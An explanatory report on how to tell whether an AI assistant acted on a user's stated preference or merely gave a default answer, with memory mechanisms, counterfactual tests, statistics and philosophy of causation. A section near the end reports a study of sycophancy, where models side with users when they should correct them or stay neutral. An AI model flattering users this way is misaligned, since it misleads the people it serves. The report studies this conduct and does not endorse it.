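# Telling whether an AI assistant used a stated preference or gave a default answer

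## Two explanations for the same fitting answer

Many AI assistants now adapt their answers to the person asking, which developers call personalisation. If a user mentions a diet or a dislike of long emails, the assistant should take account of it, whether in the same conversation or in one held weeks later. It is often hard to tell whether it did, because assistants also have standard answers that they give to anyone, and a standard answer will suit some users by luck.

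Suppose a user writes, "I do not drink alcohol," and later asks what to serve with lunch. The assistant suggests sparkling water. The remark about alcohol may have helped produce that answer, or the assistant may suggest sparkling water to nearly everyone who asks about lunch and would have done so without the remark.

The remark about alcohol is a *stated preference*, which is something the user has said they want, in the conversation or in stored memory. The *default answer* is what the model gives to a request when it has no information about the user. It is usually a spread of answers, because a model's word choice is partly random. If 70 of 100 default answers to the lunch question contain no alcohol, then 70% is the *baseline rate* at which defaults satisfy this preference. The model *used* the preference if the preference was among the causes of the answer it gave.

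Companies face the same problem when they test their products. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 description of ChatGPT's memory, gives the example of checking whether a vegetarian who asks for help with meal prep gets vegetarian-friendly ideas. A model that suggests lentil soup to everyone would pass that check without any memory. Testers could catch this by also running the model without memory and comparing the answers.

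### How a preference reaches the model

A language model does not, by itself, keep anything from one conversation to the next. For each reply it receives one long text, its input, which contains all the information it has about this particular user. In the simplest case, the input includes the preference because the user typed it a few messages ago and the software resends the whole conversation with every new message.

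A preference from an older conversation also arrives as text. When ChatGPT first gained a memory, the programmer Simon Willison got it to print its hidden instructions, which described a note-taking tool called "bio" whose notes would appear in the input of future conversations (*Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, 2024). A year later, in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (2025), Willison reported that the software kept a detailed summary of past chats and put it into the input of each new one. The prompt template in *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of how models handle remembered preferences, consists only of a heading, a list of memories, and then the task. *MAPLE* (2026), a design for assistants with memory, adds a selection step. Before the model writes, the program analyses the request, fetches only the relevant preferences, and puts them into the input with an instruction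 to apply them.

A preference can be lost before the model starts its answer. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that memory does not retain every detail and that ChatGPT looks for past context only when it seems likely to improve the reply. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that Claude does not store sensitive topics, such as health or religious beliefs, by default. So if someone tells Claude that they avoid alcohol because of a liver condition, Claude may have no record of this in their next chat. If it has no record and suggests sparkling water, it did not use the preference, even though the suggestion fits.

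Users often have little way of knowing what is in the input. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had donated their data, and found that only 4% came from an explicit request to remember or forget something. The wording of the answer may not reveal what was in the input either. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalisation over time, the researchers gave the model a summary of past conversations and told it to tailor its answers without directly stating that it had the summary. An answer may therefore depend on the user's remark about alcohol even if it never mentions alcohol.

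### What happens inside the model

The software first cuts the input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of processing stages, called *layers*, then revises these lists. The numbers the model computes along the way are its *activations*. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

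Within a layer, components called *attention heads* move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the standard design, the remark about alcohol can affect the word "sparkling" only if some heads carry information from the remark to the position where the model picks the drink, perhaps in several steps. If the activations come to hold the information that this user does not drink, they contain what this report calls a *user representation* (many papers say "user model").

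The default comes instead from the model's *weights*, the fixed numbers that are set during training and are the same for every user. The two sources are not fully separate, since the weights also determine what the attention heads carry forward, but the default remains even if the remark is removed from the input. The same word can therefore have different causes. Someone with access to the activations can at least look for the cause, while a user sees only the text.

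### Where default answers come from

A model is first trained on a large body of text, from which it learns which words usually follow others. But the frequency of words in ordinary text doesn't fully explain its default answers. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", up to eight times each. *Oak* made up 95% of the answers about trees, and in 28 of the 96 categories a single answer made up at least 80% of replies. A program that chose from the same pool of answers in proportion to word frequency would have given the top answer about 12% of the time, but the models gave it 63% of the time.

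Later training narrows the answers further. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed one open model, Olmo-3-7B, through its training. They asked it 4,442 open questions 30 times each and counted a question as concentrated if at least 20 of the 30 answers agreed:

| Stage of training | Concentrated questions |
|---|---|
| Reading text | 17.8% |
| Imitating example conversations | 35.8% |
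| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 46.2% |
| Practising tasks that a program can check | 51.5% |

Parikh also found that imitating example conversations was the largest single step and that later stages changed little. This is compatible with the result from Vo and colleagues, because Parikh measured how close a model's answers are to those of other models, while Vo and colleagues measured how often a model repeats itself.

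Many of these defaults change when the request is reworded. Across four models, only about a quarter of the concentrated answers persisted in everyday rewordings. Asked for a random number, the version of Olmo trained on example conversations answered 42 in 73% of samples, but in only 13% when the question was about, say, a raffle ticket. Its default butterfly was more stable. It always answered *Monarch* when asked for a random popular butterfly, and still did in 93% of everyday rewordings, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. A baseline rate therefore applies to a particular request. In the lunch example, the default for "what should I serve with lunch?" may not be the default for "what goes with grilled fish on the terrace?"

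Ratings shape defaults too. In the usual procedure, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lays it out, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the assistant to score well with it. The same paper cautions that some of those choices record no settled preference at all. The procedure also pools everybody. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved what that pooling amounts to when raters differ and the reward model cannot see who rated what. It ranks answers by a voting rule, the Borda count:

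$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b)$$

Here $A$ is the set of possible answers and $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$. A tie counts as one half, as does comparing an answer with itself. An answer's score is its average chance of winning a comparison.

In an invented example, 100 raters rank three lunch drinks. Fifty-five like wine best, then sparkling water, then beer. The other 45 do not drink alcohol, so they put sparkling water first and are indifferent between wine and beer. Wine beats water 55 to 45, but water has the higher Borda count, 0.65 to wine's 0.61, because nobody puts it last. Training on these ratings would push the assistant towards sparkling water for everyone, including the majority who prefer wine. The proof assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, so for a real assistant it describes a tendency.

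An and Du (2026) conclude in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that an assistant can sound like "the safe average" because of the statistics of its training, and not only because its makers trained it to be careful.

*When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) suggests a different drink. It models an assistant that fills in whatever the user left unsaid from what it knows about the population. If the assistant asks no questions, its best guess is the larger group's taste, which on the invented panel means wine. Real models may do some of each, so the baseline rate needs to be measured rather than deduced.

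Default answers can be cautious, merely common, or both. A *cautious* default is one that hardly anyone could object to, such as water, which suits drivers, children and people who do not drink alcohol. A *merely common* default is the answer the model gives most often. *Oak* is merely common, since no one would have objected to *birch* either. Sparkling water could be either or both. A cautious default tends to satisfy restrictions such as no alcohol or no nuts whoever is asking, so a fitting answer to a user with such a restriction is weak evidence that the model used it. A default will seldom match a preference for tomato juice with every meal, so a fitting answer there is stronger evidence. Models can also have defaults about the user, such as assuming that an unknown user is American.

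No single default answer could please everyone. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) had a simulated population choose among eight good answers to each of many open-ended requests. The most popular answer won a majority for only about half of the requests.

### What counts as understanding the preference

People say that an assistant "understood" what they wanted, and the word bundles together several claims that can be true or false separately. In the lunch example they are:

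1. **Present.** The remark about alcohol, or a memory note that records it, is in the input when the model answers.
2. **Represented.** The activations hold the information that this user does not drink.
3. **Used.** That information is among the causes of "sparkling water".
4. **Carried over.** It also shapes answers to requests that share none of its wording, such as a dessert recipe or a toast for a wedding.
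5. **Withheld where irrelevant.** It leaves the answer alone when the user asks how yeast works.

In this report, a model understands a preference if it uses the preference, carries it over to new situations and leaves it out where it is irrelevant. The preference must be present in the input and represented in the model, but that is not enough. This definition does not cover whether the model experiences anything.

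AI assistants often fail to act on preferences they can recall. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences of invented users, twice for each preference. One test asked about the preference directly ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?"). The other set a task where the preference should matter, such as planning a spring picnic, and a judge model compared the answer with one from the same model without memory. Claude 4.6 Sonnet recalled 99.3% of explicitly stated preferences, yet even the best systems acted on no more than about two-thirds of what they could recall. The researchers then took 722 cases in which one memory system, Mem0, had recalled a preference but failed to act on it, and added the preference to the input as a plain sentence. The model still did not act on it in 16% of cases.

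A default answer is sometimes the right one, even when the model has access to the user's preferences. This is easy to overlook because more personalisation sounds better. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) has models decide whether to apply each stored preference or suppress it as irrelevant or out of place. One of the prompts in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instructs the assistant to prefer a clean generic answer to one with unrelated personal details forced into it. When Willison asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume, the picture included a sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives. ChatGPT had evidently used his location, which he had not wanted in the picture.

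A preference and a default can also both contribute to one answer. OpenAI published two ChatGPT itineraries for Singapore, one written without memory and one with the memory of a user who likes wildlife photography and needs strong air conditioning. Both included the same two conservatories at Gardens by the Bay. In the version with memory, ChatGPT called them the obvious tourist choice and added that they suited this user because they were photogenic and cool. It would probably have suggested the conservatories anyway, though the user's preferences may have made them a little more likely. Only the version with memory included a full day of wildlife parks. In the lunch question, the remark about alcohol might raise the chance of an alcohol-free answer from 70% to 98%. The preference would then make a real difference, but most users who got sparkling water would have got it without the remark.

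The difference between the two explanations matters at the next request, even though the user gets water at lunch either way. If the water was only the default answer, nothing protects the user when they ask for a risotto recipe, because the usual one contains white wine. Feng and colleagues illustrate the danger with an assistant that has stored a peanut allergy and then recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts. In their tests, the systems acted least often on preferences that concerned health.

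## Why one answer cannot tell the two apart

A fitting answer is weaker evidence of use when the baseline rate is high. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, puts a number on this. For two competing explanations the convenient version is the odds form:

$$\frac{P(U \mid F)}{P(D \mid F)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(D)} \times \frac{P(F \mid U)}{P(F \mid D)}$$

Here $U$ means that the model used the preference, $D$ that the preference played no part and the model gave its default answer, and $F$ that the answer fits. The left side is the odds between the two explanations after seeing the answer. The right side is the odds before seeing it, multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of a fitting answer under one explanation divided by its probability under the other.

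Suppose that 90% of default answers to a lunch request contain no alcohol, and that a model using the preference always complies. If both explanations start out equally likely, one alcohol-free answer raises the odds that the model used the preference to 1/0.9, or 1.11 to 1, which is a probability of about 53%. Ten independent alcohol-free answers raise the odds to 2.87 to 1, or about 74%. Now suppose the same user asks for a cocktail, and only 5% of default answers are alcohol-free. Starting again from even odds, one alcohol-free suggestion multiplies the odds by 20, which raises the probability to about 95%. It would take 28 alcohol-free lunch answers to reach the same probability.

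If the default answer always fits the stated preference, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and no number of answers will change the odds. For example, a user who asks what to pour into a toddler's cup will presumably get milk or water whatever they have said about alcohol.

Also, asking the same question ten times may not give ten independent answers. It does if the 90% means that the model suggests wine at random one time in ten. But the 90% could also mean that the model always suggests water for nine lunch requests out of ten and always suggests wine for the tenth. In that case, the first answer moves the probability to 53% and the other nine only repeat it, so a tester would need ten different requests. The very stable defaults that Vo and colleagues found, such as the *Monarch* butterfly, behave this way.

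An answer that goes against the preference can be more informative than one that follows it. If an assistant that used the preference always followed it, a single suggestion of wine would rule out use. Real models are less consistent. In the earlier case, the remark raises the chance of an alcohol-free answer from 70% to 98%. If we start with a 50% probability that the assistant used the preference, an alcohol-free answer raises that probability to only 58%, while an answer with alcohol lowers it to 6%.

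The starting odds matter too. A sceptic who begins at 1 to 9 gets to about 69% after the alcohol-free cocktail, not 95%.

### When removing the preference changes nothing

The obvious next step is to delete the remark about alcohol and ask again. If the answers change by more than chance would explain, the remark made a difference. If they don't, the model may still have used the remark.

Philosophers call this difficulty *pre-emption*. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies their standard example to neural networks. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she had not thrown. In the lunch example, the remark about alcohol corresponds to Suzy's rock and the default to Billy's. The model may suggest sparkling water because this user does not drink, even though it would have suggested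 it without the remark.

The deletion test rests on an idea that the philosopher David Lewis made precise in 1973. An event E *causally depends* on an event C if E would happen with C but not without it. Mueller points out that Lewis considered such dependence sufficient for causation but not necessary. So if deleting the remark changes the answer, the model used the remark, but it may have used the remark even if the answer stays the same.

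Lewis tried to account for causes whose removal would not change the outcome by counting chains of dependence as causation. Suppose the remark produces a representation of the user, and by the time the model picks a drink, the default no longer affects the choice. The choice then depends on the representation, which depends on the remark, so the remark counts as a cause of the choice even though the model would have picked the same drink if the remark had been deleted at the start.

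This repair oddly implies that a boulder rolling towards a hiker can cause the hiker to survive, because the hiker ducks in response to the boulder and survives by ducking. Mueller expects that in neural networks the last step of a chain will quite often not depend on the first, even when each step depends on the one before, because information usually has many routes through the network. So even if a remark changed the activations and those activations affected the answer, the answer may not have depended on the remark.

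Doubts about pre-emption led Lewis to revise his theory, a change that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* calls fairly radical. The later theory also counts influence on how or when an event happens. This suits language models rather well, since a remark can change the probability of an answer without changing the answer. If a remark raises the chance that the assistant suggests an alcohol-free drink from 90% to 99.9%, enough repeated runs will show the difference. But if the default chance is already 99.9%, the remark can add hardly anything. Mueller describes the same problem with two neurons, either of which can produce nearly the full effect alone. Removing one makes little difference, so a researcher who tests them one at a time may wrongly dismiss both.

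Andreas and Guenther (2022) define causation without relying on removal. For one event to cause another, they say, both must occur, and the second must still follow from the first once we set aside the information about whether the second occurred. They show that this handles both pre-emption and *overdetermination*, where two sufficient causes act together. But to apply it to the sparkling water, we would have to know how the model gets from the remark to the drink, which is the point in dispute. Mueller similarly doubts that theories of this kind would make it easy to tell causes from strong correlations in practice.

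Mueller advises keeping the removal tests, which switch off an active component, and adding tests that switch on an inactive one. Similarly, researchers can add a stated preference to requests where the default answer would not satisfy it, such as the cocktail request, or reverse the preference. If adding the preference makes the cocktail alcohol-free, the model can use the preference. That makes it more plausible that the model also used it in its answer about lunch, but doesn't prove it.

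It is unclear how often pre-emption happens with users' preferences. Mueller writes about components inside a network, where researchers have found backups that take over when another part is switched off. When Mueller wrote, no one had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in large language models, and Mueller grants that causes in a network usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the preference went unused when the default nearly always fits it, and better evidence when the preference could easily have changed the answer.

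### Does the cause matter if the answer is right?

A user who wanted an alcohol-free drink and got one might reasonably not care whether the assistant used their stated preference or gave a default answer. Philosophers have debated a similar question about intelligence.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagines a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints the next line. It does the same at every turn. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

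Block also describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant moves are not evidence that he is brilliant. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls *psychologism*.

On the other side, Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett. Dummett thought that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker of a language, we could credit it with knowing that language just as we credit a human speaker, however different its mechanism. Someone applying this view to assistants could reply that only behaviour matters to the user.

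An assistant that suggested water only by default may still put wine in the risotto. That possible difference in behaviour gives the user a good reason to care about the cause. Dummett's position, which Block takes to cover potential as well as actual behaviour, allows for this. Even someone who cares only about behaviour therefore needs to know what the assistant would do with other requests, and they can't learn that from the lunch answer.

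Block's machine would also pass this test, because by definition it has a sensible reply to everything. No change of request could expose it, so one would have to look inside. It is less clear that a user should mind. If two assistants would give equally good answers to every request in every situation, the difference between them may matter for whether we call them intelligent, but no user would get a worse recipe because of it.

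Block considers the objection that the machine's list of conversations would be impossibly long. By a rough estimate, there are $10^{15}$ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour-long conversation might use 100 of them. That makes $10^{1500}$ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, which seems fair for an argument about the concept of intelligence. But the objection does apply to real assistants, which cannot store an answer for every combination of preference and request. If an assistant's answers keep fitting a stated preference across many unforeseen requests with low baseline rates, it is very probably working them out from the preference.

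Simpler methods can produce some of the same behavior. Block mentions a hybrid machine that combines some stored conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to keywords such as "father". An assistant might similarly avoid wine whenever the word "alcohol" appears in its input. It would be using the preference in the sense that the user's remark affects the answer, but it might also refuse to explain how wine is made.

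### Can people tell by reading the answer?

The calculation at the start depends on knowing the baseline rate. Users rarely know it, so they have to judge by whether an answer seems meant for them.

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, compared human and model judgements at three stages of personalisation, using 550 conversations from 50 real users. They first had a model extract facts about users from past conversations, then collected 5,949 human judgements on whether those facts were justified. A frequent error was generalising too far, such as concluding from one translation request that a user "is learning French".

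In the next stage, people made 11,919 judgements of relevance, deciding whether a given fact should affect the answer to a new request. Each of the three annotators said yes about 20% of the time, while the models said yes 40–60% of the time.

In the last stage, five models wrote answers using the facts that most annotators had considered relevant. The annotators compared each one with a generic answer, shown in random order, and rated their preference on a five-point scale with 3 as neutral. The average rating across 1,101 judgements was 3.18, and the annotators judged 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than the generic ones.

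This experiment measured the quality of answers, not whether people could tell which ones used the user's details. An annotator might see immediately which answer used them and still prefer the other. To test recognition, the researchers would have had to ask which answer had been written with those details. The annotators were also three paid workers judging on behalf of strangers, and they agreed with one another only moderately. Still, if personalised answers are often no better than generic ones, as the result suggests, a good answer is only weak evidence that the model used anything about the user.

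An explicit mention of a preference, such as "Given your interest in machine learning", suggests that the information reached the model and affected at least that phrase, but it may not have affected the rest of the answer. *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025) notes that answers that begin "as a marketing expert" and then never return to the user's expertise can be functionally indistinguishable from generic ones. Zhang and colleagues found that such mentions made almost no difference to human ratings, although several of the models they used as judges gave higher ratings to answers that included them.

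People can also see personalisation where there is none. In a classic demonstration, reported in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a questionnaire about their interests and a week later handed each of them a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, mostly from a newsstand astrology book. 38 of the 39 students accepted "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" as true. On average, the students accepted 10.2 of the statements and rated the sketch about 4.3 out of 5 for how well it revealed their basic characteristics.

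Forer called such statements universally valid and said a client's confirmation of them is useless. In this report's terms, their baseline rate is close to 100%. The students' opinion of the questionnaire also had oddly little to do with the evidence. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch 2 out of 5, but still gave the questionnaire a 4. Forer warned that overall ratings mislead more than judgements of individual statements, so a user would do better to ask which details of an answer would be wrong for somebody else.

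The Forer effect, also called the Barnum effect, also occurs with predictions that people believe come from AI. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) had 238 people play an investment game and then showed them made-up predictions about their investing. The reference group, who received favourable predictions labelled as AI, had an estimated validity rating of 5.10 out of 7 and a personalisation rating 0.23 points higher. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower on validity, so people were probably responding partly to flattery.

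Public testimonials have a further bias. *Divination by Prompt*, a 2026 study of fortune-telling with chatbots on Chinese social media, attributes reports of "scarily" accurate readings partly to the Barnum effect and partly to people being more eager to post about hits than misses.

Actual personalisation, where information about the user changed the answer, is different from perceived personalisation, where the user feels that it did. Users may get this feeling just from choosing the settings themselves. In *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026), a study of people who customise their chatbots, some participants described theirs as more reliable because they had set its preferences and boundaries. The researchers caution that this may not reflect any real improvement. An answer can also be personalised without the user feeling that it was. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an assistant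 that drew on context about participants changed their decisions, but ratings of trust and quality were poor indicators of that influence. The researchers recommend measuring changes in decisions directly alongside what people report.

People who test a system informally can still see a pattern that isn't there. Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018), in *Dice in the Black Box*, asked 12 people to write about emotional events while a meter supposedly tracked the mood of their writing. The meter actually moved at random with each word of more than four letters. The median rating of the meter was "slightly accurate", though with 12 people that is only suggestive. Several participants had experimented with the meter as they wrote. One typed "father" and then "trust", saw the meter rise both times, and took this to mean that it counted family and trust as good things. To tell whether the words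 mattered, the participant would have needed to know how often the meter rose for other words.

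## Changing the preference and measuring the answers

A tester can make the comparison that the participant with the mood meter left out by running a *counterfactual test*. They send the assistant the same request many times, change only the preference that comes before it, and measure how the answers differ.

### Five versions of one request

Suppose the request is "Suggest a cocktail for tonight." The tester prepares five versions of the input:

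| Version | What the user says before the request |
|---|---|
| Original | "I do not drink alcohol." |
| Removed | Nothing |
| Reversed | "I only like drinks with alcohol in them." |
| Unrelated | "I like my emails short." |
| Reworded | "I'm teetotal." |

The model, its settings and the request stay the same throughout. Each run needs a new conversation without access to the earlier ones. Otherwise, the assistant might save a note during the first version and read it during the second.

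The *removed* version gives the baseline rate. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) measured something close to it for six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3. A judge model scored how strongly each answer relied on a given preference, reported on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model's average score was between 78 and 88 when the preference suited the situation and was in the input, but fell to between 11 and 16 when the researchers removed the stored memories.

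That is a large drop, but the baseline was low partly by design. While building the test, the researchers had a model choose among four candidate replies, three times per case, without seeing the preference. They discarded the case if the model picked the reply that followed the preference more than once. This would tend to screen out requests like the lunch question, where the default answer already fits the preference. They also removed all 16 memories at once, so the drop can't be attributed to the one preference alone.

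The *reversed* version makes a default answer easiest to detect, because no drink can satisfy both the original preference and its opposite. If the assistant ignores the stated preference, it will suggest alcohol-free drinks equally often in both versions.

Deleting the remark removes the preference, but it also removes any sign that the user has said something about themselves, which might affect the answer on its own. The *unrelated* version includes a remark about emails to keep that sign in place.

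The replacement has to be chosen with some care, as Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) found in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* when they examined a common test of personalisation. In that test, researchers swap a user's history for a stranger's and treat the drop in accuracy as the effect of knowing the user. Their model categorised news articles using six earlier articles from the user's profile. It was right 79.4% of the time with the user's own history and 69.2% with a random stranger's.

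Most of this gap came from the topics, since a stranger's articles are usually about other subjects. When the researchers supplied only the six category labels, the gap between a reader's own history and a random one was still 86% as large. When they then built false histories from other people's articles, matched on category and similar in wording, the gap shrank from 10.1 points to 0.9. The random history also did worse than hiding the history, which gave 74.5%. Removal therefore measures whether the information helps, while a careless replacement also measures how much the wrong information hurts. In the cocktail test, "I collect Burgundy" would be a bad choice of unrelated remark because it could itself affect the answer.

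Close matches are not always available. *Less Is Personal* (2026) compares a user's profile with five controls, ranging from content-matched records to a swap of the entire profile, and leaves out records that have no match.

The *reworded* version tests how much the answers change when the preference is phrased differently but means the same thing. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) notes that formatting and phrasing can change a model's response even when the request is substantively the same. If rewording the preference as "I'm teetotal" changes the answers as much as leaving it out does, the tester may have measured the model's sensitivity to wording rather than its use of the preference.

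### How many answers are enough

Because a model's word choice is partly random, the tester needs many answers per version. Suppose they first try the lunch request, and the assistant gives 30 alcohol-free answers out of 30 with the remark and 27 out of 30 without it. A difference of three answers could easily be chance.

Fisher's exact test shows how easily. Three of the 60 answers contain alcohol. If the remark made no difference, each of those three was as likely to turn up in one group as in the other. The probability that all three land in the same group is

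$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{30}{3}}{\binom{60}{3}} \approx 0.24$$

where the factor of 2 covers both groups. Researchers conventionally want this number below 0.05 before they call a difference real, so 30 against 27 settles nothing. It doesn't show that the remark had no effect, either. With 60 answers per version and the same rates, 60 against 54, the probability would fall to about 0.03.

The cocktail request gets 30 alcohol-free answers out of 30 with the remark and 2 out of 30 without it. The same calculation gives a probability of about $10^{-14}$. The sample is no larger than before, but alcohol-free answers are rare by default here, so the remark can change most of the answers.

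Counting works when the tester cares about one property, such as alcohol. A more general definition compares everything the model might say. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, say that a user's background $B$ has a causal effect on the answer $Y$ if there are two backgrounds, $b_0$ and $b_1$, for which

$$P_Y^{\,do(B=b_0)} \neq P_Y^{\,do(B=b_1)}$$

Here $P_Y$ is the full distribution of possible answers, and $do$ means that the experimenter sets the user's background instead of just observing it. In the researchers' example, a user asks, "What color is a football?" The spelling suggests an American, so the model might answer "brown". The researchers could not directly change the model's guess about the user, so they rewrote the question in the style of another background while keeping its meaning. A stated preference is easier to change because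 it is a separate piece of text.

For ratings, Jin and colleagues take the difference within each pair of answers, flip the signs of those differences at random many times, and count how often the resulting average is as large as the real one. Free-text answers have no numerical difference, so the researchers score how similar the two answers in each pair are and test whether the typical similarity falls below a chosen level. Because two answers to an identical prompt also differ, it would make sense to set that level by comparing repeated answers to the same version of the prompt.

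Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. Jin and colleagues correct for this by dividing the usual threshold by the number of tests. Five versions make ten pairs, so the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.005.

Some researchers use quicker rules. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) compares one answer given with a piece of information in the input to four given without it. If the first answer agrees with the information, the paper calls the information influential when at most one of the other four also agrees, and non-influential when at least three do. It leaves the case unscored when exactly two agree. This rule is reasonable for the paper's trivia questions but rather coarse for preferences. In the earlier example, a remark about alcohol raised the rate of alcohol-free answers from 70% to 98%. After one alcohol-free answer, the rule would label the remark non-influential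 about 65% of the time and influential about 8% of the time. The 28-point rise would also fall just short of the 30-point change that *Would this change your answer?* (2026) requires in its automated experiments with edited prompts.

A preference may also change only a few words of a long answer. *SteerX* (2025) measures the effect on each token by comparing the raw score the model gives it with and without the user's history in the input. Many tokens' scores barely changed, while a small group changed a lot. Two dinner plans might therefore be nearly identical apart from the drink, and a similarity score for the whole text could miss the part that depends on the user.

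The evaluator can also introduce a difference. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator who could not see the user's profile preferred the answer written without the profile in 62.5% of comparisons. When the evaluator saw the true profile, this fell to 54.8% for the same answers. Replacing the true profile with a scrambled one reversed 57% of that shift. The match between user and profile therefore accounts for just over half of the shift, and the rest may come from seeing any profile at all. A judge in the cocktail test should see only the drink and a fixed question, such as whether it contains alcohol.

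### Putting a number on the dependence

Fisher's test gives the strength of the evidence for a difference, which depends on the number of answers. *Conditional mutual information* measures the size of the dependence. It is the average amount that learning the preference reduces uncertainty about the answer, once the request is known:

$$I(S;A \mid R) = H(A \mid R) - H(A \mid S, R)$$

$S$ is the stated preference, $A$ the answer and $R$ the request. $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a property that occurs with probability $q$ has an entropy of $-q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$.

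An assistant receives the same request from two equally large groups of users, one that prefers to avoid alcohol and one that prefers to drink it. It suggests an alcohol-free drink to 100% of the first group and 20% of the second. Overall, 60% of its answers are alcohol-free, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. Once we know the preference, the remaining entropy is zero for the first group and 0.72 bits for the second, or 0.36 bits on average. Knowing the preference therefore reduces the uncertainty by about 0.61 bits. If the assistant suggested sparkling water to everyone, there would be no uncertainty to reduce, and the result would be zero.

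Cukier (2026), in *A Conditional Mutual Information Analysis of Response Variety in Language Models*, applies this quantity to the phrases before and after a query, and distinguishes two ways it can be zero. The query alone may fix what follows, as "Carpe" fixes "Diem", which is the case for an assistant that always suggests water. Or what follows may vary but have no connection with what came before, as when an assistant picks drinks at random for everybody. The tester can tell the two cases apart by looking at the spread of answers. Cukier also shows that the quantity can't exceed the uncertainty in the preference or in the answer, whichever is smaller. With two equally common preferences and a yes-or-no property, that limit is one bit.

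The score depends on the mix of preferences the tester chose. If only one user in ten avoided alcohol, the same assistant would score 0.21 bits instead of 0.61. Small samples also inflate the score. The lunch result of 30 against 27 would score about 0.05 bits, although chance could easily explain the difference. The measure is also conditional on the request, so an assistant can score near zero for lunch and high for cocktails.

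### A general habit with a specific answer

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used both replacement and reversal. Its framework, PRISK, tests 13 models for side effects of personalisation such as *sycophancy*, where a model sides with the user when it should correct them or stay neutral.

The researchers sampled 1,000 queries that had drawn sycophantic answers and ran each one again under 20 different user profiles. For 57.8% of the queries, at least three quarters of the profiles produced sycophancy, which the researchers called a general tendency. Only 5.5% were profile-specific, meaning that at most a quarter of the profiles produced sycophancy. The other 36.7% were mixed.

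When the researchers reversed the preference in the profile, so that a user who had favoured A now favoured B, 94.8% of the responses switched sides. This suggests that the profile does affect the answers, although the previous result alone could be taken to mean that it hardly matters and that the model flatters everyone by default.

The two results are compatible because the first experiment measures whether the model took the user's side, and the second measures which side that was. A model that agreed with everyone about whether to rent or buy a home would tell people who like renting to rent and people who like buying to buy. All 20 profiles would get a sycophantic answer, so the tendency to agree would be general, but every answer would flip when the user's preference did. A model that recommended renting to everyone would never flip, and one that picked a side at random would flip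 about half the time.

A tester who counted only whether the user got an agreeable answer would have missed almost all of the preference's effect. The 94.8% also may not hold for ordinary requests, because the reversal experiment used questions on which the model can drop a neutral stance and adopt the user's. A preference may have less influence on a recipe.

### When the answer changes for the worse

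A changed answer may still suit the user badly. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PREFDISCO*, tested 21 models from 2024 and 2025 on ten sets of problems, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and social reasoning. The simulated users had preferences about how to explain the answer, such as less jargon or more reassurance. Each model worked under three conditions:

- **No preference.** The model received only the problem.
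- **Discovery.** The model had instructions to find out the user's preferences by asking questions, within a limit of five turns.
- **Known preference.** The model received the full list of preferences at the start.

Judge models graded how well each answer met each preference and weighted the grades by importance. The researchers then placed the discovery score on a scale between the other two:

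$$100 \times \frac{\text{discovery} - \text{no preference}}{\text{known preference} - \text{no preference}}$$

If a model scores 3.0 with no preference, 4.0 with known preferences and 3.2 after asking questions, the result is 20. A negative result means the answers suited users less well than generic ones.

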